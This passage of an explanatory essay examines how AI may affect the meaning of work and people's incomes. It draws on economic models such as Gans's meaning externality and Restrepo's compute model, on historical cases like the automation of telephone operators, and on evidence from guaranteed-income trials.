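The firm must now pay 90 to keep her, so the developer can charge up to 90 for the machine. At that price, the developer gains 10 a day and the firm loses 20, because it used to pay 70 for the same work. The worker moves to her alternative and is as well off as before. Together, the three are 10 a day worse off, and the firm's output is unchanged.

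After the demonstration, buying the machine is sensible because keeping the worker would now cost more than supplying the machine. The harm came from the demonstration, which destroyed something worth 20. Gans calls this a meaning externality. An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. If a firm developed the machine for its own use, its costs would rise from 70 to 80, so it would drop the project. But it would have no reason to count the loss at other firms, whose workers might hear of the machine and want higher wages even if their employers never adopt it.

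Gans separates improving a machine from publicising it. A developer who cuts the machine's cost from 80 to 75 gains 5, and so does society. Publicity, by contrast, can raise the developer's profit without making the machine any better. Suppose that workers half believe the first demonstration and lose only 10 of the 20. The wage rises to 80, and the developer can at best break even. If a second, more convincing demonstration makes them lose the other 10, the developer's profit rises from nothing to 10.

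Developers in the model also have a reason to target meaningful work. Imagine a second job with the same alternative of 100, where the worker gets 10 from useful output and never felt that she made a special difference. Her wage is 90, so replacing her with the machine saves real resources, and society gains 10. The developer earns 10 a day from replacing either worker, and so has no reason to prefer the replacement that benefits society. SmarterArticles adds that in the model a task can become worse than neutral once it reminds the worker daily that a machine could do it. If that reminder makes the job worth 5 less to the first worker, her wage has to be 95, and the developer earns more by targeting the job that used to be more meaningful.

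So far the firm has borne the loss, because the worker had no slack and would have left without a raise. A worker with some slack bears part of the loss herself. Suppose her old contract paid 78, which made her 8 better off than in her best alternative. After the demonstration, the firm needs to raise her pay only to 90 to keep her. The raise costs the firm 12, and she loses her advantage of 8.

### How much depends on the assumptions

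The example depends on the 20, which many workers may never have had. A claims clerk knows that if she resigned, the firm would advertise her job the next day. If she already feels that a stranger could replace her, a machine can do little to make her feel less needed. One answer is that when another clerk takes over her desk, some other task goes undone, so her work still adds something to what people as a whole achieve. A software company, by contrast, can run another copy of its program without taking anybody away from other work. But clerks may not think about their jobs this way.

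The example also assumes that the worker's alternative keeps its value, which is more reasonable for a machine that does one task than for a general AI. Suppose that 20 of the 100 came from making a difference in some other job, and that the demonstration covers that job too. Her alternative falls to 80, so she will stay for 70. The firm's costs don't change, the machine remains unused and the developer earns nothing. But she is 20 a day worse off, and her loss won't appear in wage or employment figures. A general AI could therefore do more of this kind of harm than the example suggests, with less of it falling on employers who might object.

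Gans acknowledges a philosophical difficulty, according to SmarterArticles. The model counts experienced meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct. If the machine already existed, the worker was less needed than she thought, and the developer only told her so. Wanting to be needed is also awkward, since a nurse on a fever ward may feel less necessary after a vaccine ends the disease, and few people would count that against the vaccine. The worker in the example has a stronger complaint, because nobody gets a better or cheaper product in return for what she loses. But real demonstrations often do lead to such products, and that gain could easily outweigh the lost meaning.

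To test the central claim, researchers could show a randomly chosen group of workers a convincing demonstration of AI doing their task, and show a second group something unrelated. They would then find the lowest pay each person would accept to do the task again by hand. Everyone would need a guarantee of further work, so that fear of losing it didn't affect the results. A third group could learn that an equally good human was available, which would show whether being replaceable by a machine matters more than being replaceable by another person. If the demonstration made no difference to the pay people asked for, the meaning externality would probably be small.

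No study seems to isolate the effect of a machine that stands idle. The European robot study that Gans draws on can't do this because it covers industries that had already installed robots. Pay figures also don't clearly support the idea that firms make up for lost meaning. Dur and van Lent found that higher wages did not compensate people who wanted a useful job and lacked one, which suggests that workers would bear much of the loss.

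### What fear of replacement does to people at work

The most relevant recent studies measure fear of replacement, which mixes the loss of meaning with worry about money. In one, published in *Frontiers in Public Health* on 24 November 2026, researchers surveyed 337 people working in information and communications technology in China, according to Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026). Participants first rated how much they worried that technology would replace employees, how meaningful they found their work, and how much they tended to overwork. A month later they answered questions about burnout.

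People who feared replacement more also overworked more, and the link was stronger among those who found their work meaningful. Those who overworked had more signs of burnout a month later. SmarterArticles writes that the risk of displacement "drives" burnout, but the study's design can't show that. The researchers measured burnout only once, so they can't tell whether it rose. Anxious people may also be more likely both to fear AI and to overwork, without the fear causing the overwork.

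The result fits Gans's model only loosely. Someone who no longer makes a difference gets less out of the job, which doesn't readily explain why they would work more. Overwork is easier to explain if people still hope to prove that they are needed, or want to be the last to lose their jobs.

Other workers seem to respond by pulling back. As 张 (2026) describes in *AI与人*, the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues surveyed people in 18 industries about the fear that their whole occupation would disappear. Probst contrasts a bartender whose bar closes, who can work at another bar, with a medical transcriptionist, whose kind of job may no longer exist. Frightened workers found it easier to excuse behaviour they would normally think wrong, and they reported more lateness and idle browsing. The pattern was strong in finance and insurance, where AI exposure is high, and weak in forestry and construction.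 The frightened workers may have felt that their occupation or their employer no longer deserved their effort.

*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* offers a reason for such withdrawal that is closer to Gans's. It proposes that people draw meaning from belonging to an occupation that is important and unlike others, and that a machine able to do its work threatens both qualities. In Japan, Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*, used a statistical model to try to isolate the causal effect of this anxiety. They found that the damage to mental health was concentrated among younger and self-employed people. Younger people have longer careers at stake and the self-employed have no employer to protect them, so financial worries could explain this as well as a loss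 of meaning could.

### John Henry and the diggers

There is little sign that the excavator spoiled digging for people who still used shovels, as it should have if a capable machine can spoil work merely by existing. One likely reason is that diggers had little sense of being needed to lose, since a man in a gang of sixteen knew that almost any strong man could replace him. If making a difference was worth 2 to him rather than 20, the machine would have raised the wage he needed only from 88 to 90. He could also look for work that no excavator could do, so his alternative kept its value. But nobody surveyed the diggers and they left few records, so their silence is weak evidence that they lost nothing.

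The legend of John Henry points the other way. In the American ballad, he is a steel driver, hammering a drill into rock to make holes for explosives. When his railway brings in a steam drill, he races it, wins, and dies with the hammer in his hand. In Gans's terms, he dies trying to discredit a demonstration. Most versions place the contest at a tunnel in West Virginia around 1870. Steel driving took more skill than digging, and a driver could be famous for it.

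It is hard to know how many steel drivers felt that way. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson argued in 2006 that the real John Henry was a convict whom Virginia had leased to the railway, and that rock dust probably killed him. If so, he had no choice about the job. In a different kind of song, which labourers sang while they worked, the singer says the hammer that killed John Henry won't kill him. That singer seems to care more about surviving the job than about beating a machine at it.

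A clearer modern case comes from the board game Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Humans kept playing each other in tournaments, so the program displaced no one. But Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was also in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, and most other professionals kept playing. Lee lost the chance to be the best at something rather than a sense of being needed, since nobody needs games of Go the way patients need an interpreter. His case shows that a machine can damage a vocation without displacing anyone, at least for someone whose standing depended on being the best.

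### Courtiers, society women and a Boston neighbourhood

People who no longer feel needed at work might still feel needed by family and friends, but Collier doubts this would be as pleasant as it sounds. Collier argues that when relationships are the only source of standing, people spend their lives defending their place in the group.

The duc de Saint-Simon had wealth, leisure and a place at the court of Louis XIV. By Collier's account, he spent most of his life in disputes over which families could use a heraldic emblem and who could wear ceremonial headgear in front of a duke. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and what they were wearing. According to the historian Antoine Lilti, conversation even in the famous salons was mostly political gossip. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, yet her memoirs describe much the same life at the Russian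 court.

Collier's modern example is the sociologist Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in a city in the American Midwest. The women had company, comfort and high rank, but still wanted to feel needed. They did not need to work, and only one had a job. They raised money for the opera, the symphony and hospitals, and kept their social circle closed. About a third disliked this volunteering but did it out of duty. One influential activist let slip that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying".

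Working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End got no status from their jobs. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in the late 1950s. Their evenings with relatives and old friends were warm, but the group mocked boys who did too well at school, and people who moved to the suburbs lost touch. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents could not organise to stop it, because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead.

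Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work, but not without the respect of their peers. After pay, the main benefit of jobs is that they let people earn respect for what they do, whatever family they come from. In oral histories that the American government commissioned in the 1930s, old people talked about work as much as family, and valued a job well done and the recognition it brought.

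Jobs involve contests for rank too, as Graeber's flunkies and the prestige of a full calendar suggest. Collier's examples also differ in a way that weakens the argument. At Versailles, land and lucrative posts depended on favour, so a courtier who ignored precedence put his income at risk. Ostrander's women had secure money, and Collier finds them much nicer than the courtiers. Collier's essay cites Adam Smith's view that friendship became freer once people could support themselves without patrons. An income that nobody could withdraw out of spite might have the same effect. Collier answers that people would still depend on their circle for identity, and the narrow lives of Ostrander's women support that.

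A better reply is that a life without jobs needn't consist only of relationships. Finishing a marathon in three hours is an achievement whoever the runner's parents are, and an amateur choir can admit people by how well they sing. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people's self-esteem suffers less when a society has many ways to excel, because those who do badly by one standard may do well by another. Collier accepts that courtiers were born into centuries-old feudal institutions, and that people today would start from a much saner position.

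Leisured people have sometimes lived like this. *Post-Work* (2026) recounts the commentator Matt Yglesias's view, drawn from nineteenth-century novels, that the landed gentry could use their idleness in valuable and civilised ways. Novels are a poor sample, but Charles Darwin really did live on family money and win his standing through science. In 1858 he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same theory of natural selection, and he wrote to a friend that all his originality would be "smashed". The world would have had the theory without him, but he published anyway, and other scientists went on respecting him for the work.

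## Who keeps an income when the work goes

Kelly Eden, a magazine writer, used to draft emails for the owner of a chocolate company at 50 cents a word. The work wasn't a calling, but it helped pay for the writing she cared about. In 2024 the owner told her he would use ChatGPT instead.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article that tells her story also quotes Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He says that even people who accept Graeber's view of such jobs should worry about eliminating them: "This is the hollowing out of the middle class." Secretaries, paralegals and assistants earn a reliable salary, and these positions have often given people without connections a way into better office jobs.

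According to the income premise, people like Eden keep a livelihood, either by finding other paid work or by having some claim on the income the machines generate.

### What happened to the telephone operators

In the early 1900s, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches in over half of the American network.

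Similar towns switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used such differences to measure how automation affected workers. They studied 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched.

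Feigenbaum and Gross tracked individual operators by finding the same women in the census ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records. They then compared operators in cities that automated with operators in cities that didn't, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

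| Effect of automation on operators ten years later | All ages | Over 25 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Share still working as telephone operators | −8 points | −12 to −14 points |
| Share with any job | −4 points | −7 points |
| Share in a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | +10 points | +6 to +9 points |

The figures look small because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry. The harm fell on women who would have made a career of it. Among women over 25, employment fell by more than half as much as the number of operators did, so roughly one in two women who lost the career had no paid work a decade later.

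A 1933 government survey covered 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. The other 27 had neither returned to the company nor found other work. Many of those who found jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

Girls who reached working age after the change did much better. Automation reduced the share of young women working as operators by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the estimate doesn't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Among young women who worked, more became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and more took restaurant jobs, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants.

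Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new work for young women once the exchanges stopped hiring them. The recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Depression, when employers needed fewer extra office staff.

After telephone exchanges were automated, the income premise held for the young women who came later, but many of the operators who lost their jobs never recovered their earnings. Employment figures for young women don't show those losses. The people who end up better off may not be the ones a machine freed from work, and statistics for a whole city or country can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

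### Sixty years of slow wages

Early industrial Britain took much longer to adjust. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as this period of slow wage growth was ending.

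In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of national income and the shares of workers and landowners shrank. Owners then invested much of their profit. By 1840, when a labourer who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80, there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, so wages began to keep pace with output.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes part of this with newer data. He finds that output per worker rose 38 per cent and that workers' share of national income hardly changed. The two accounts differ partly because Britain's manufactured goods fell in price faster than the things workers bought. Wages roughly kept up with output when both are adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, but they bought only a little more food and housing. Profits did take a larger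 share of national income, mainly at the expense of landowners.

Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did too. Output per worker grew by only 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, and wages by 12 per cent. The population was also growing so fast that, judging by earlier experience, wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Mill had blamed population growth for the same disappointment.

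If Allen is right, owners took most of the gain from machines for two generations. There was little gain to take if Crafts is right, which makes the period less of a warning about machines but also a poor guide to a technology that raises output quickly. In either case, handloom weavers' earnings collapsed as power looms spread, while the national average rose slowly.

### New work, and whether AI will do that too

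Economists call jobs that didn't exist before "new work", such as secretarial posts in industries that had never had them. New work is the main reason two centuries of automation have not left most people unemployed. In a 2026 paper summarised in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found that between 2011 and 2023, 18 per cent of American workers were in jobs introduced since 1970.

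New kinds of jobs pay more than older ones do for similar workers, because few people have the required skills yet. This pay advantage shrinks as more people learn those skills. It is four times as large for jobs that arise from new technology as for other new jobs, such as conference planner.

But the people who get new work are often not the ones who lost jobs to machines. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold the new jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. Graduates are more likely to hold them than people who stopped at high school. In 1950 much new work was in factories and offices, but the new jobs open to people without degrees are now more often in health and personal services, which tend to pay less. A 58-year-old claims clerk could therefore lose her job and not get any of the new ones, even in a decade that creates many.

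AI may also break the pattern. In the past, employers usually had to hire a person for a new task because nobody had yet built a machine for it. A general AI could start on many new tasks as soon as somebody described them. The higher pay for new work depends on the skill staying scarce for some years, so it might never appear if AI learned the skill within months. People may keep a lead for a while in tasks so new that AI has few examples to learn from, but a short lead would not justify years of training.

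Autor expects AI to create jobs for "AI babysitters", who check and correct its output. He told the New York Times that they would be "bored silly". Those jobs would at least pay a wage, but they would depend on AI continuing to make mistakes that people can catch.

### Who does the last 10 per cent

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job", and that this part grows to fill the working day. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when this would happen and when the firm would employ fewer people instead.

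The answer depends heavily on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work of drawing up a contract, at almost no cost. Each lawyer can then produce ten times as many contracts, and competition reduces the price by 90 per cent. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to the price:

| Elasticity of demand | Contracts sold, compared with before | Lawyers needed for every 100 before |
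|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 316 |

In this example, Amodei's prediction holds only if the elasticity is at least 1. That is plausible for software, since businesses could use far more of it, but much less plausible for wills or tax returns, because most people want only one.

Better work can also keep people employed. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend longer on strategy, which may decide a case. Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It works best when the remaining tasks are essential and people do them better with more time.

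Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their wages may rise. If software does the most expert part instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while wages fall. Autor and Neil Thompson developed this argument, and Gans uses it to warn against treating an AI exposure score as a forecast of job losses.

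All of this assumes that AI stops at 90 per cent. A person who does the last essential step has a strong position because the rest is useless without it. Gans writes that once a machine can plausibly do that step too, the effect on wages becomes less predictable, because the firm has an alternative.

### When growth no longer needs workers

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers what might happen if AI could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and the supply of compute kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy, logistics and science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Supplementary work might include hospitality, design, live performance and academic economics.

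In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because compute is more valuable elsewhere. People therefore still have jobs, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work.

If AI does some of every kind of work, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output that each unit of compute produces. Total wages are A × H. With A set to 1 and H to 100, the totals change as follows:

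| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers' share of income approaches zero, although their pay never falls. Supplementary work doesn't let them earn more than the ceiling on wages, because people keep doing it only while their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

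Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. The argument is valid under his assumptions, but he concedes that it fails if production also needs land, energy or other limited resources, because the zone would have to compete with AI firms for them. He replies that AI would help expand these supplies and that wages and rents together would still rise, but that helps people who own land more than it helps their tenants.

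Some workers can also lose severely even when a guarantee holds for workers as a group. Suppose an hour of a claims clerk's work would take $40 of compute to replicate. If a breakthrough made that one kind of work a hundred times cheaper for AI, the most she could earn for it would fall to 40 cents an hour, and she would need another skill that was harder for AI to copy. Restrepo expects gradual change if a shortage of compute slows automation. If compute is plentiful and better algorithms arrive suddenly, wages can fall overnight for people whose last remaining task AI can now do, while people whose tasks it can't yet do earn large premiums.

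By the spring of 2026 there were signs of such premiums. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on data centres earned about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other sites. AI was creating well-paid work, but a displaced copywriter could not quickly move into it.

### Jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of harm from AI so far is among young people looking for their first jobs. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same occupations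 had held steady or grown.

AI may not be the whole cause, because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. But the three economists compared jobs within the same firms, and the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. It was also stronger where people used AI mainly to automate tasks than where they used it for assistance.

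Other evidence from the same period shows little effect on employment as a whole. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American jobs had not shifted much faster since ChatGPT's release than it had when computers and the internet spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in Danish chatbot users' earnings or hours. These results are compatible with the payroll data, because people in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. All three studies end before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they can't show how those agents have affected employment.

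Having fewer jobs for beginners would matter even if the work were dull. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, point out that automation often replaces routine entry-level jobs, which give young adults a way into the workforce. They worry that losing these jobs could also reduce upward mobility. Turnover among telephone operators was high, so they estimate that automated exchanges may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the young women in some age groups.

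Many people also learn their trade by doing dull junior tasks. A trainee lawyer who reads four hundred leases learns what an unusual clause looks like. The sociologist Matthew Beane found that trainee surgeons learn open surgery by doing it, because the senior surgeon needs their help, but a surgical robot lets the senior surgeon work almost alone while trainees watch. Few of the trainees became skilled with the robot, and those who did often had to practise outside the official programme.

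Beginners also cover the cost of their training by doing routine work, and the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modelled how AI could disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and spends $20,000 of its partners' time teaching her. If her document review is worth $80,000, the firm breaks even. If AI cuts the value of that review to $10,000, the firm loses $70,000 a year on her. It might recover this once she is skilled, but by then a rival could hire her. Letting other firms do the training would be cheaper, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few senior lawyers.

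The firm could ask trainees to work for nothing or to pay for their own training. That would suit people with rich parents and close the route into office work that Johnson wants to protect.

AI may also help beginners learn. In a study of more than 5,000 customer service agents, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 15 per cent on average, and much more among new staff. Agents who had used it still did better when the software was down, so they had apparently learned from it. A law school could have AI generate practice cases. This addresses the worry about skill better than the worry about money, since somebody would still have to support the trainee while she practised.

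### Training for another job

Retraining would let people keep an income by moving them into work that still pays, and some programmes succeed. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied American workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. To estimate the effect of retraining, he used the fact that some case officers approved more applications than others. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

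Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid people for jobs in particular industries. Participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the year after training. The programmes selected applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not hold for everyone a machine displaces.

Retraining also depends on there being jobs to train for. One of the most successful programmes in the trials, Per Scholas in New York, trained people for computer support, which is now exposed to AI. If new jobs keep appearing and last, retraining is a good answer for those young enough to benefit. If AI can do each new job soon after people learn it, people will spend more of their lives training for careers that keep getting shorter.

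### A thousand dollars a month

Cash payments don't depend on there being another job. The best American evidence on them comes from a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, and people were assigned to the two groups at random.

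The participants were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes, averaging about $29,900 per household before the trial. The researchers used surveys, employers' reports to the state, and time diaries that participants kept on a phone app. At the end, 96 per cent of participants were still answering the surveys.

| Outcome | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Recipient's own income, not counting the payments | −$1,800 a year |
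| Household income, not counting the payments | about −$3,300 a year |
| Share of recipients in work | −3.9 percentage points |
| Recipient's working week | −1.4 hours |
| Working week of recipient and partner together | −2.4 hours |

Recipient households received $11,400 a year more than those in the control group and earned about $3,300 less, so they were still about $8,000 better off. Most recipients kept working. Those who stopped or stayed out of work account for most of the drop in hours, probably because many low-paid jobs don't allow people to work a little less.

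Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They also spent slightly more time on travel other than commuting and on managing their finances. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, self-improvement and looking for work. People in their twenties may have studied more, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The researchers asked about pay, benefits, schedules, treatment by managers and much else, and found that the money did not lead to better jobs. They could rule out a wage increase of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients spent longer between jobs, about 8.6 months on average instead of 7.8. They were more likely to apply for work, but may have sent fewer applications, and the jobs they applied for were no different. More of them had ideas for a business, but the number who started one did not clearly increase.

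Recipients spent nearly all the money as it came, mainly on everyday goods and services. Their wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the control group. They were more likely than the control group to report a disability during the trial, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor, but the difference had faded by the end.

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities don't seem to make up for the reduction in work. But by Russell's standard, extra leisure for people on low incomes counts in the policy's favour. He would be disappointed that it came to less than an hour and a half a week, though a small increase is what one would expect from a payment too small to live on and certain to end after three years.

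Smaller trials are less informative. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American cash programmes between 2017 and 2025 that paid out $481 million. In the 30 randomised trials that reported on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but results varied so much between trials that this average is indistinguishable from zero. Where the dropout rate is known, it averaged 37 per cent. In the four largest trials, employment fell by 3.2 percentage points.

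The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 programmes and reaches the opposite conclusion, that cash strengthens employment. It gives weight to studies without random assignment and to participants' own accounts. The group campaigns for such payments and funded some of the early programmes, while Corinth and Mayhew work for the American Enterprise Institute, which Arthur Brooks used to run. Corinth and Mayhew's reading is better supported because the large trials can detect a modest effect and most of the small ones can't.

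Both sides are arguing about whether cash discourages work, but that matters less if the work has gone. None of these trials tested that situation. Participants could still look for jobs, and most of those in the OpenResearch trial had one. A payment of $12,000 a year would replace less than a quarter of a clerk's lost $50,000 salary. Paying that amount to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the country's output in 2025. The trials can't show the effects of the taxes needed to raise that much.

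### Owning part of the machines

In Restrepo's model, taxes on wages could not fund such payments for long, because nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. He suggests either redistributing that income to everyone or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, prefers to spread private ownership through retirement accounts and easier ways to invest. Lichtenberg cites his warning that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. But easier ways to invest don't help people who have no money left at the end of the month to buy shares.

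At a return of 4 per cent, a person would need a stake of $300,000 to live on $12,000 a year. Giving that much to every American adult would take about $80 trillion, nearly half of everything American households owned in 2025. If AI made the economy several times larger, the same stake would be a much smaller share of the total, so it would become affordable in the same future in which people needed it. Workers displaced before then would need some other income.

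Alaska has shared public wealth on a small scale since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, the governor cut the payment by about half. Alaskans could absorb the loss because most of them lived mainly on other income.
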